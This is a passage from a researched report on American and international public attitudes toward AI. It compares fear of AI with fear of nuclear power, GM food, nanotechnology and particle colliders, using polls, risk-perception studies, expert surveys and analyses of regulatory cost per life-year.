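Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November, and in the spring of 2023 prominent researchers published open letters about the dangers of AI. The series can't show whether people reacted to the product, the warnings or the heavy news coverage of both. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that does not affect the later jump.

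Other pollsters found that opinion of AI kept getting worse after 2023. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, reports that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell by seven points. Much of the change may therefore have come from undecided people forming an opinion, as happened with nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

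Gallup, however, found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The cooling was most pronounced among young adults, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern in that group, particularly about jobs. These trends are hard to combine. Pew asks about feelings, Quinnipiac about expected harm and Gallup largely about business, so opinion may have moved on some of these and not on others.

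A steady average can also hide large opposite shifts. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. The national figure stayed at about 46 percent. The presidency changed parties during this period, and the new president favoured rapid AI development, so some people may have been judging the government's approach as much as the technology.

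The warnings of September 2026 had no visible effect on answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The share expecting more harm than good was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, a difference well within the margin of error. Complaints about the pace of AI also predate the warnings. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent held that view in May, in another *Economist*/YouGov poll.

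People may still have listened to the warnings, which were about catastrophe. Someone can take them seriously without changing their mind about whether AI will make everyday work or shopping better or worse. Quinnipiac's March release included no figure on human survival to compare with September's 73 percent. YouGov had earlier found that concern about the end of the human race rose from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, and its September headline described concerns as "rising quickly".

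### Jobs, fakes and misuse

Americans worry more about what other people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions.

YouGov's June 2025 survey asked the same people to rate several dangers of AI. Sixty-three percent were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50 percent about growing dependence on technology, 49 percent about a loss of human creativity and drive, and 46 percent about less face-to-face contact. Only 16 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race.

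Jobs are the other major worry. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Gallup's figure in 2026 was 79 percent, up from 73 percent. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic in Quinnipiac's poll, with 81 percent expecting fewer jobs. But most people seem to expect other people to lose their jobs, since only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48 percent were not concerned at all.

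Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while opinion on health care was almost evenly split. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to accept AI that helps a human expert, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, and are more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. Almost none of the research reviewed dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across the full range of mental work. We therefore know much less from academic research about public fear of very powerful AI than the number of studies suggests.

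Many people who are familiar with AI still worry about it. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited, by 12 percent to 3 percent. People who use AI view it more favorably than others do. In 2025, YouGov found that 51 percent of weekly users expected it to benefit society, about twice the share among all Americans. But Rutgers University reports that 48 percent of daily users were worried about it in 2026.

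### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Across those countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned and 16 percent were more excited. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16 percent in South Korea.

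Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. According to GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity, and the pessimism to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs in richer countries.

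The explanation is plausible, because people in poorer countries were also more hopeful about GM food. But it does not explain why South Korea, a rich country, was the least worried in Pew's survey. Brazil is even harder to explain, because it was among the most worried countries in one survey and the most optimistic in the other. The difference may come from the questions, since a Brazilian can feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect it to be good for the country.

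### Concern without salience

An issue's salience is how much it matters to people when they vote or act, rather than what they say when a pollster raises it. By this measure, AI has been a minor issue. In *The Argument*'s June 2026 poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

Surprisingly, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made voters only slightly more likely, if at all, to rank it as a top political issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, while about 2 percent thought it likely and did. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 6 percent of voters overall. Because the figures are rounded, the true share could be several points higher or lower than 7 percent.

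Many of the 27 percent may not have really meant their answer. Jain argues instead that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Both interpretations could be partly right, and the poll cannot separate them.

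How highly people rank AI as a concern also depends on the question. In Public First's 15-country survey, just over a third of people ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. That share is much higher than 6 percent because people expect AI's worst effects in the future, so they are more likely to choose it when asked about the next five years. A voter who has to pick two issues today will probably pick prices or health care.

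Even voters who care a great deal about AI may not know which party to support. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Worry also has not stopped people from using AI. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the year to March 2026, while opinion of it worsened.

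### Do warnings of extinction work?

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms, and others read about its benefits, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

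The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry that one danger can use up. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. An experiment with headlines also can't show what happens when one kind of story dominates the news for months.

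Warnings of extinction may fail to move people even if they don't distract them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of such warnings produced no mass movement, and give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, so a message that everyone will die makes them defensive. They also underestimate exponential growth, so they struggle to believe that AI could improve very quickly. Finally, they engage most easily with things that relate to their own experience, and an AI takeover doesn't.

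A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. A participant therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

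Of the six types of message, those about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but ranked only fourth even there. Internet search data suggest a similar pattern. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous open letters and summits, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

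The test is useful but limited. People who find a message the most compelling of four may not sign a petition or change their vote because of it, and the test included only three of the many messages campaigners could use about extinction. One badly received sentence, about an AI therapist, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The jobs messages did well, but in the focus groups, people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, but they also want to reduce extreme risks, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

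Trippenbach and colleagues' psychological explanation is weaker than their data. Their claim about death comes from terror management theory, and in a study published in 2022, some twenty laboratories failed to reproduce one of that theory's best-known effects. Fear of nuclear war also moved millions to protest. They reply that the protesters had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the trouble with extinction from AI is that people have no example of it, rather than that it involves death.

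The paper also predates September 2026, when the heads of the companies themselves gave the warnings. The polls that month measured concern more than salience, so it is too early to say whether those warnings moved people more than earlier ones did. The AI issue that had become prominent in major American election races by that autumn was the much more concrete one of data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. In March, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and 24 percent supported one. When Quinnipiac offered the opponents three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

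## Which earlier technology does the fear of AI most resemble?

Of the four earlier technologies, nuclear power is the closest match, because people associate both reactors and AI with catastrophe and distrust the companies in charge. But people also worry that AI will take their jobs, which few feared from reactors. Some AI researchers warn that their own work might kill everyone, a warning few nuclear engineers gave about theirs. Unlike with reactors, people may also use AI themselves several times a day.

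### Several technologies in one survey

Comparing separate polls about different technologies is risky because a small change in wording can shift the results by tens of percentage points. A few surveys avoid this problem by using the same question for each technology. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) covers AI and three of the four earlier technologies. In September and October 2024, interviewers asked people in the 27 EU countries and eight others whether each technology would have a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on "our way of life in the next 20 years".

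| Technology | Positive, EU 2021 | Positive, EU 2024 | Most hopeful EU country, 2024 | Least hopeful EU country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 73% | 76% | Sweden, 90% | Romania, 54% |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 70% | 67% | Finland, 81% | Austria, 43% |
| Nuclear energy | 46% | 56% | Czechia, 77% | Austria, 33% or less |
| Artificial intelligence | 61% | 55% | Malta, 69% | Romania, 40% |

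AI and nuclear energy had the lowest scores of the nine technologies on the list. Nuclear energy has long scored low, and it already trailed well behind biotechnology in the Commission's 2005 science survey, which did not ask about AI. In 2021, AI was still 15 points ahead of nuclear energy.

Part of AI's fall may come from a change in survey method, since the pandemic led several countries to use online questionnaires in 2021. The three largest falls in the EU, in Luxembourg (15 points), Latvia (14) and Ireland (14), were all in countries where the method changed completely. But the ten EU countries where this happened have only about a seventh of the EU's population. Even if the change had caused a 15-point drop in all ten, it would have lowered the EU average by only about 2 points, so most of the fall is probably real. The rise in support for nuclear energy looks even more likely to be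 real, since support grew by 21 points in France and 19 in Germany, where the method stayed the same.

European countries' views of AI only partly match their views of nuclear power, which suggests that people may not dislike the two for the same reasons. Austria was among the least hopeful countries about both. But in France, 66 percent expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect and only 44 percent expected the same of AI. The Maltese were the most hopeful about AI, but only 49 percent were hopeful about nuclear energy. Romanians were the least hopeful about AI and nanotechnology and among the least hopeful about biotechnology, so their view of AI may reflect a wider doubt about new technology.

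These figures measure expected benefit, not perceived risk. Someone can think reactors are dangerous and still want them because gas is expensive. The labels are also broad. "Biotechnology and genetic engineering" includes medicines, which Europeans liked even while they rejected GM food, so the 67 percent is weak evidence of whether AI resembles GM food.

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 15 global risks, Americans rated harm from AI almost the same as harm from synthetic biology, which the questionnaire described as including genetic engineering. Tables from the Center for the Governance of AI show that respondents gave both an average likelihood of 45 percent, the lowest on the list. On a scale of impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), AI scored 2.29 and synthetic biology 2.33, compared with 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. About 15 percent of respondents said they did not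 know how serious the harm from AI would be, roughly twice the share who said so about natural disasters.

At that time, AI most resembled nanotechnology, another technology that most people knew little about. Much like opinion of nanotechnology a decade earlier, opinion of AI was mildly favourable, and many people had no view.

Fear of AI was also much weaker than fear of nuclear war, at least until recently. When pollsters in 2023 gave people a list of possible threats, about 17 percent picked AI or robots, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 38 percent for climate change (Rethink Priorities, 2024). In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, an estimated 4 percent of American adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, which placed it below the other four specific threats. Concern has risen since then, but no recent poll has repeated these comparisons in the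 same form.

### AI on the psychometric map

Slovic's map of dread and the unknown would allow a better comparison if the same people had rated AI and the older technologies on it. The Basel Risk Norms come closest, since they include both AI and nuclear energy. But Hussain and colleagues analysed the items as a whole rather than comparing individual technologies, and the AI ratings were collected before most of the participants had talked to a chatbot.

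*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports newer ratings, collected in April 2025 from 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of login details, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet and generative AI. They first rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated the hazard on nine scales close to the classic ones, five for dread and four for the unknown.

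Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both factors, which places it in the same corner as reactor accidents and DNA technology on Slovic's 1987 map. It resembles nuclear power only partly, however, because the same participants rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards. They considered malware and the two kinds of theft the most dangerous, with scores close to the top of the scale.

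The most likely explanation is that the unknown factor had little to do with how dangerous people thought a hazard was. Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard, but it was generally only weakly related to the unknown factor. Older research also found this weak relationship. AI stood out on the map mainly because people found it unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity alone did not make them rate it as dangerous.

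The wording probably affected the results too. The researchers defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example, so participants may have been thinking of a tool that makes mistakes and hardly at all of a machine that escapes human control. Because all seven hazards were digital, the study can't show whether people dread AI as much as they dread nuclear reactors.

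The classic scales also don't fit AI well. On one, people rate whether death from a hazard is immediate or delayed, which makes sense for reactors and handguns but not for deepfakes. Carbone and colleagues asked about immediate or delayed effects instead. None of the nine scales covers losing a job, being deceived or becoming dependent on a machine, though people say these are among their biggest worries about AI.

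### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied opinions of many possible developments in AI rather than treating it as a single hazard. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from raising living standards to seeing humans as a threat. Each of 1,100 Germans rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

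When the ratings were averaged for each statement, perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variation in how positively people saw the 71 developments. Benefit had the larger weight (0.71, compared with −0.50 for risk), and expected likelihood had no significant effect.

The 96.4 percent figure is inflated, partly because asking whether something is useful and then whether it is positive is close to asking the same question twice. That overlap also inflates the weight on benefit. Averaging many people's answers raises the figure too, as it did in the older psychometric studies.

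Even so, the pattern resembles the response to GM food. Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans who saw no use for GM food mostly rejected it, whether or not they thought it was risky. In the German study, people also seemed to judge AI at least as much by how useful it was as by how dangerous it was. But people see a use for some kinds of AI and not for others, so opinion varies far more between applications of AI than it did between GM soya and GM maize.

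### A danger to society, less so to oneself

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults online (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for three groups. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| | For society | For the average American | For you personally |
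|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Large benefit | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Twice as many people saw a high risk for society as saw one for themselves, but there was no such gap for benefits. Many people evidently think AI will be bad for the country but they will cope. This is consistent with the polls on jobs, in which people mostly expected others to lose theirs.

Optimism about oneself probably explains part of the gap. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers to compare themselves with people of the same age and skill. Both groups thought they were less at risk of cyber threats than their peers, and the information technology workers thought so more strongly. They can't nearly all have been right. But some of the gap may be reasonable. A false video that swings an election harms society but does little to any one viewer, and people more naturally describe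 extinction as a danger to humanity than to themselves.

Unlike with AI, people worried more about nuclear power's risk to themselves than to society in general. In the 1970s, many Americans thought the country needed more reactors but did not want one in their own area. People can see a reactor, and those who live nearby would be the first to suffer from an accident, whereas a chatbot doesn't put the people of any one area at greater risk.

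Local opposition to AI data centres closely resembles opposition to nuclear power. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found 65 percent of Americans against a local AI data centre, and Gallup found 53 percent against a local nuclear plant. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the 12-point difference may not mean much, but data centres are at least as unwelcome as reactors. The objections differ, though, since opponents of data centres worry mostly about electricity bills and water rather than accidents.

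### Moral opposition and party politics

The Wisconsin survey also tested whether people reject AI as wrong in itself, as many do with GM food. About 26 percent agreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence", while 50 percent disagreed and 24 percent took neither side. Nearly 29 percent agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 36 percent thought that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

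Moral opposition to AI therefore seems less common than moral opposition to GM food. In the surveys by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, about half of Americans were absolute opponents of GM food. The questions differed, and the Wisconsin survey offered a neutral answer. But even among people who did not choose that answer, only 35 percent said that creating AI was wrong.

Gray and Schein's objection to the GM food surveys also applies to the Wisconsin survey. Some respondents may have expected AI to kill people or take their jobs, and agreed for that reason that creating it was wrong.

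Many people still have moral concerns about AI that stop short of outright rejection. In the Wisconsin survey, 59 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries "that should never be crossed", and 64 percent agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Only 40 percent agreed that it would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. The common complaint about GM food was that it tampered with nature, while the concern about AI seems to be more about the line between people and machines.

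Party affiliation made almost no difference to perceived risk. Among Democrats, 48.7 percent saw a high risk to society, compared with 49.5 percent of independents and 47.0 percent of Republicans. Support for federal funding of AI research differed a little more by party, with 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in favor.

That finding may already be out of date. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. Some of that gap may come from YouGov's different wording and panel, but the parties may also have moved apart on AI in the intervening year. Nuclear power also divides the parties, with Republicans more favourable, but both have recently become more supportive of it.

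### The five technologies compared

The table brings together the evidence on AI and the four earlier technologies. Some entries are judgements rather than measurements, because no survey has asked the same people about all five technologies and all ten features.

| Feature | AI | Nuclear power | GM food | Nanotechnology | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | High for catastrophic AI, lower for everyday tools | Very high | High in early American ratings | Moderate to low | Extreme scenario, but few were afraid |
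| Novelty | High | High in the 1970s, now moderate | High when it went on sale | High, and many had never heard of it | High |
| Control | Some over one's own use, little over development | Very little | Some, if food has a label | Little, because few knew they were exposed | None |
| Everyday use | Frequent and deliberate | Indirect, through the power grid | Mostly unnoticed | Mostly unnoticed | None |
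| Visible benefit | Clear to many users | Clearest when energy is scarce | Little for shoppers | Small improvements to products | Scientific knowledge |
| Trust in developers | Low | Low after Three Mile Island | Low in Europe | Fairly high for scientists | Little evidence |
| Moral opposition | About a quarter of Americans | Some, partly over weapons and waste | About half of Americans, more in France and Germany | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
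| Politicisation | Weak in 2025, apparently growing | Moderate | More between governments than parties | Very little | Very little |
| Signal events | Deaths linked to chatbots, but no large accident | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Mad cow disease, an unrelated scandal | None that lasted | None |
| Expert opinion | Deeply divided | Mostly reassuring | Mostly reassuring about eating it | Optimistic, but worried about missing research | Almost all reassuring |

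AI resembles nuclear power in the dread it provokes and in the public's distrust of its developers, and it resembles early GM food in its novelty. It has less in common with nanotechnology than it did in 2018, when most people still had little to say about AI. It resembles particle colliders mainly in the size of the imagined disaster. AI differs from all four technologies in three ways.

### Using what one fears

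Many people have deliberately used AI, whereas they had little experience of deliberately using any of the earlier technologies. Half of Americans had used AI to research a topic by March 2026. By contrast, people used nuclear electricity without knowing which power plant it came from, and most people who ate GM soya or wore sunscreen containing nanoparticles did not realise it.

Regular use makes people somewhat less afraid of AI, but Rutgers found that nearly half of daily users were still worried. This counts against the idea that AI frightens people mainly because it is new.

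Cars may be a better comparison than any of the four technologies. The psychometric studies found that people considered cars dangerous and wanted them to be much safer, yet people drove every day. Americans now seem to want something similar from AI, since more told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down than stop.

But the comparison with cars doesn't fit catastrophic risk. Drivers feel in control of their cars, and no car crash can kill everyone. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has some control over whether the emails are any good, but none over what an AI company builds next year. People can therefore see the AI on their phone as an ordinary product and still dread what AI might become. In the Italian study, people were rating the ordinary product, which may be why they considered it one of the least risky hazards.

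Regular use also makes it harder for people to express their fear of a technology by boycotting it. European shoppers could give up GM food with little sacrifice. A regular user who gives up AI loses time, and perhaps a competitive advantage at work. Low boycott rates are therefore weak evidence that people are not really worried.

### Competing with people

Unlike the earlier technologies, AI can also do work that only people used to do. Reactors replaced coal plants, and GM soya replaced other soya. Both put some people out of work, but hardly anyone thought they would make human workers unnecessary in general. In the European Commission's survey, 30 percent agreed that AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, and 40 percent disagreed.

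People worry about more than wages. They seem to fear both that machines will take over human roles and that they will perform them badly. Germans in the Brauner study thought it much more likely than AI specialists did that AI would make people lonely. In the Wisconsin survey, only 20 percent of Americans agreed that generative AI could tell right from wrong, and 22 percent agreed that it could make the right decisions without human supervision.

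The fear of being replaced by AI probably most resembles the long-standing fear of automation, from weaving machines to industrial robots, rather than the fear of any of the four technologies. People who feared radiation wanted better containment, and people who disliked GM food wanted a label or a ban. Safety improvements of the kind that would have calmed opponents of nuclear power may not reassure people who fear being replaced, since an AI that works perfectly is the most likely to take their jobs.

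### Specialists who disagree

The most unusual feature of AI is that many of its own specialists warn about its dangers. Nuclear engineers mostly told the public that reactors were safe, and biologists mostly said that GM food was safe to eat. Almost all physicists who commented on the colliders dismissed the danger. In each of these cases, the public worried more than the specialists did.

A direct comparison suggests that this is still true of many AI academics. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany, to rate the same 71 statements. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

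| Average rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics expected more from AI than the public did, and saw more benefit and less risk in it. They thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control within ten years, and much more likely that it would improve people's health. They were not more optimistic about everything, because they also thought it much more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people.

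The researchers also estimated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit:

- academics: overall value = −10.1 + (0.62 × benefit) − (0.20 × risk)
- public: overall value = −3.6 + (0.70 × benefit) − (0.36 × risk)

Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the academics, and about twice as much for the public. The public's greater weight on risk explains almost none of the average gap between the two groups, which comes from different beliefs about what AI will do. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the academics' equation gives about −20, almost exactly the public's own score. Putting the academics' ratings into the public's equation gives about zero, slightly more favourable than the academics' own score.

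The academic sample has limits. The researchers recruited the academics through their own contacts, published email addresses and recommendations. Half of the academics had no more than five years of experience, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. They worked at universities, mostly in one country, rather than at the companies that build the most powerful systems.

Larger surveys of specialists have had more worrying results. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of those invited did not reply, so the true shares could differ. But even half those shares would be unusually high for a technology that its specialists were still building.

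The two surveys contradict each other less than they seem to, because Brauner and colleagues asked about the next ten years, while the larger survey also covered the long run. A researcher can think that AI will almost certainly not destroy humanity by 2034 and still put the eventual risk at 10 percent. The academics in the German study were less worried than the public on average, but their answers also varied more.

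The warnings from AI specialists have partial precedents. Nanotechnology scientists worried more than the public about a few risks that nobody had researched. Genetic engineering is a closer precedent. In 1974, two decades before GM food reached the shops, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Most of them later decided the danger was smaller than they had feared, so by the time shoppers became alarmed, the specialists were reassuring them. With AI, the specialists' warnings and the public's worry have grown at the same time.

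Social amplification of fear usually starts with an accident or a disclosure, which journalists and campaigners then interpret. With AI, experts themselves can amplify fear by warning of disasters that have not happened, according to an argument by Neri and Cozman that Brauner and colleagues cite in their review of earlier research. Those warnings may still be right, but until the danger has killed someone, specialists can only describe it, and the public has no accident to check the description against.

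It also changes the role of trust. After Three Mile Island, people distrusted the plant's owner, so they did not believe its reassurances. Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies, but some of those leaders say the technology is dangerous. Someone who distrusts them can accept the warning and conclude that the wrong people are in charge, or dismiss it as a way to make the product sound powerful. In the *Politico* poll, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing.

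### Which match holds for which fear

The fear of AI includes several distinct fears, which resemble the fears of different earlier technologies. Fear of a catastrophe that ordinary people can't control is most like fear of nuclear power, and so is opposition to AI data centers. Doubts about whether a particular use of AI is worthwhile are more like the European reaction to GM food, where people asked what it was for before they asked how safe it was. Worry about the AI people already use looks more like worry about cars, and worry about jobs resembles earlier fears of automation.

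Nuclear power is probably the most useful comparison, but the timing is very different. More Americans favoured than opposed building reactors until the Three Mile Island accident, more than twenty years after the first commercial plant opened. Less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, and without any comparable accident, most Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

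## Which patterns of public fear went with good regulation?

Public fear helped make the rules strict for nuclear power and for GM food in Europe, but strict rules can be good or bad. These cases and studies of many more risks suggest that the amount of fear roughly predicts how much regulation a technology gets, but poorly predicts how well the regulation works. Fear seems to have done the most good when it was about a specific failure that somebody knew how to fix.

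### Four tests of a good rule

People who call a rule good can mean at least four things. The rule may have reduced harm. Its drawbacks, including any benefits people give up, may be proportionate to the harm one could expect it to prevent. The authorities may have tightened or loosened it as evidence arrived. And most of the public may have been willing to accept it. A rule can pass one test and fail another, so the table scores each separately. Nuclear power has two rows because American safety rules and the German closures had very different effects.

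| Case | Harm reduced | Costs in proportion | Revised with evidence | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: American safety rules | Probably | Doubtful | Tightened quickly, relaxed slowly | Partial |
| Nuclear power: German closures | No, because coal replaced much of the power | No | No | High in 2011, lower by 2023 |
| GM food: European rules | Little sign of harm to reduce | Doubtful | Very slowly | Fairly high |
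| Nanotechnology: American and European rules | Too early to say | Mostly yes | Slowly | High, but few people knew |
| Colliders: no outside regulator | Apparently no harm to reduce | Yes | Safety case improved, oversight did not | High, apart from a few critics |

These scores involve a lot of judgement. Someone who counts only reactor accidents would score the American nuclear safety rules highly, but someone who also counts the coal smoke that people breathed because utilities built fewer reactors might conclude that the rules caused more deaths than they prevented. That depends on how many reactors the rules stopped, which nobody knows, because slowing demand and bad management also stopped many.

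The score for the European rules on GM food depends heavily on what matters most. They may be the best on the list for public consent, because shoppers who objected could avoid GM food while farmers went on feeding GM soya to their animals. But they may be among the worst if lives matter most, because Europe's example and its market discouraged poorer countries from growing GM crops. It isn't obvious how much of the loss of life to blame on Europe, though, since a Philippine court revoked the permit for Golden Rice.

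The public accepted nanotechnology partly because many people didn't notice it, which isn't quite the same as consenting to it. Leaving colliders alone did no harm, but that doesn't show the risk was acceptable, and Kent and Ord would still object that nobody independent had checked it beforehand.

Regulation did best on cost for nanotechnology and colliders, the technologies that frightened people least. But light rules may have been enough because these technologies were less dangerous, so the pattern doesn't show that public calm leads to sensible rules.

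### What a year of life costs

Economists have a standard way to compare rules about very different dangers:

cost per life-year = (cost of the measure − money it saves) ÷ years of life it saves

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues collected estimates of the cost per life-year saved for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Costs varied even more between federal regulators.

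| Regulator | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $7,600,000 |

Spending $76 million would save ten years of life at the EPA's median cost per year of life saved, and about 970 at the highway agency's. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham calculated that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by moving its money to the cheapest ones. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

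The EPA deals with chemicals and radiation, which people tend to dread and feel unable to control, so these figures became popular evidence that fear wastes lives. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputed them, pointing out that many of the measures never took effect. The most expensive one, controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was not even a formal proposal. The EPA had implemented only eleven of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, and had often rejected the others because they cost too much. No money was being spent on the unimplemented measures, so none could be moved from them to vaccinations.

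The figures also leave out illnesses that don't kill and damage to wildlife. Tengs and Graham discounted future years of life by 5 percent a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts for about an eighth of a year. This makes measures against cancer look more expensive, because cancer often takes decades to develop. The same measure sometimes appeared twice with very different costs. One estimate for controlling arsenic from glass plants was $2.3 million per life-year and another was $51 million.

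Discounting explains only part of the gap. A 30-year delay makes a measure look about 4.3 times as expensive (1.05³⁰), but the EPA's median was almost 100 times the highway agency's. A more serious problem is that many of the measures never became rules, so the medians describe what analysts studied. The EPA's habit of rejecting the worst ideas counts, if anything, in its favour. Heinzerling also notes that moving money around within the EPA accounted for less than 2 percent of the possible gain in lives. More than half came from medicine, where cheap treatments reached too few people.

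The figure for aviation is also evidence against the idea that fear reliably leads to wasteful rules. Air crashes kill many people at once, passengers can do nothing to prevent them, and each one is on the news for days. Yet the aviation regulator did best, with the lowest median of the five. One likely reason is that investigators can usually find out why an aeroplane crashed, so the next rule can deal with a faulty part or procedure. It is much harder to find out which chemical, if any, caused a particular person's cancer.

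### Whose list of dangers did regulators follow?

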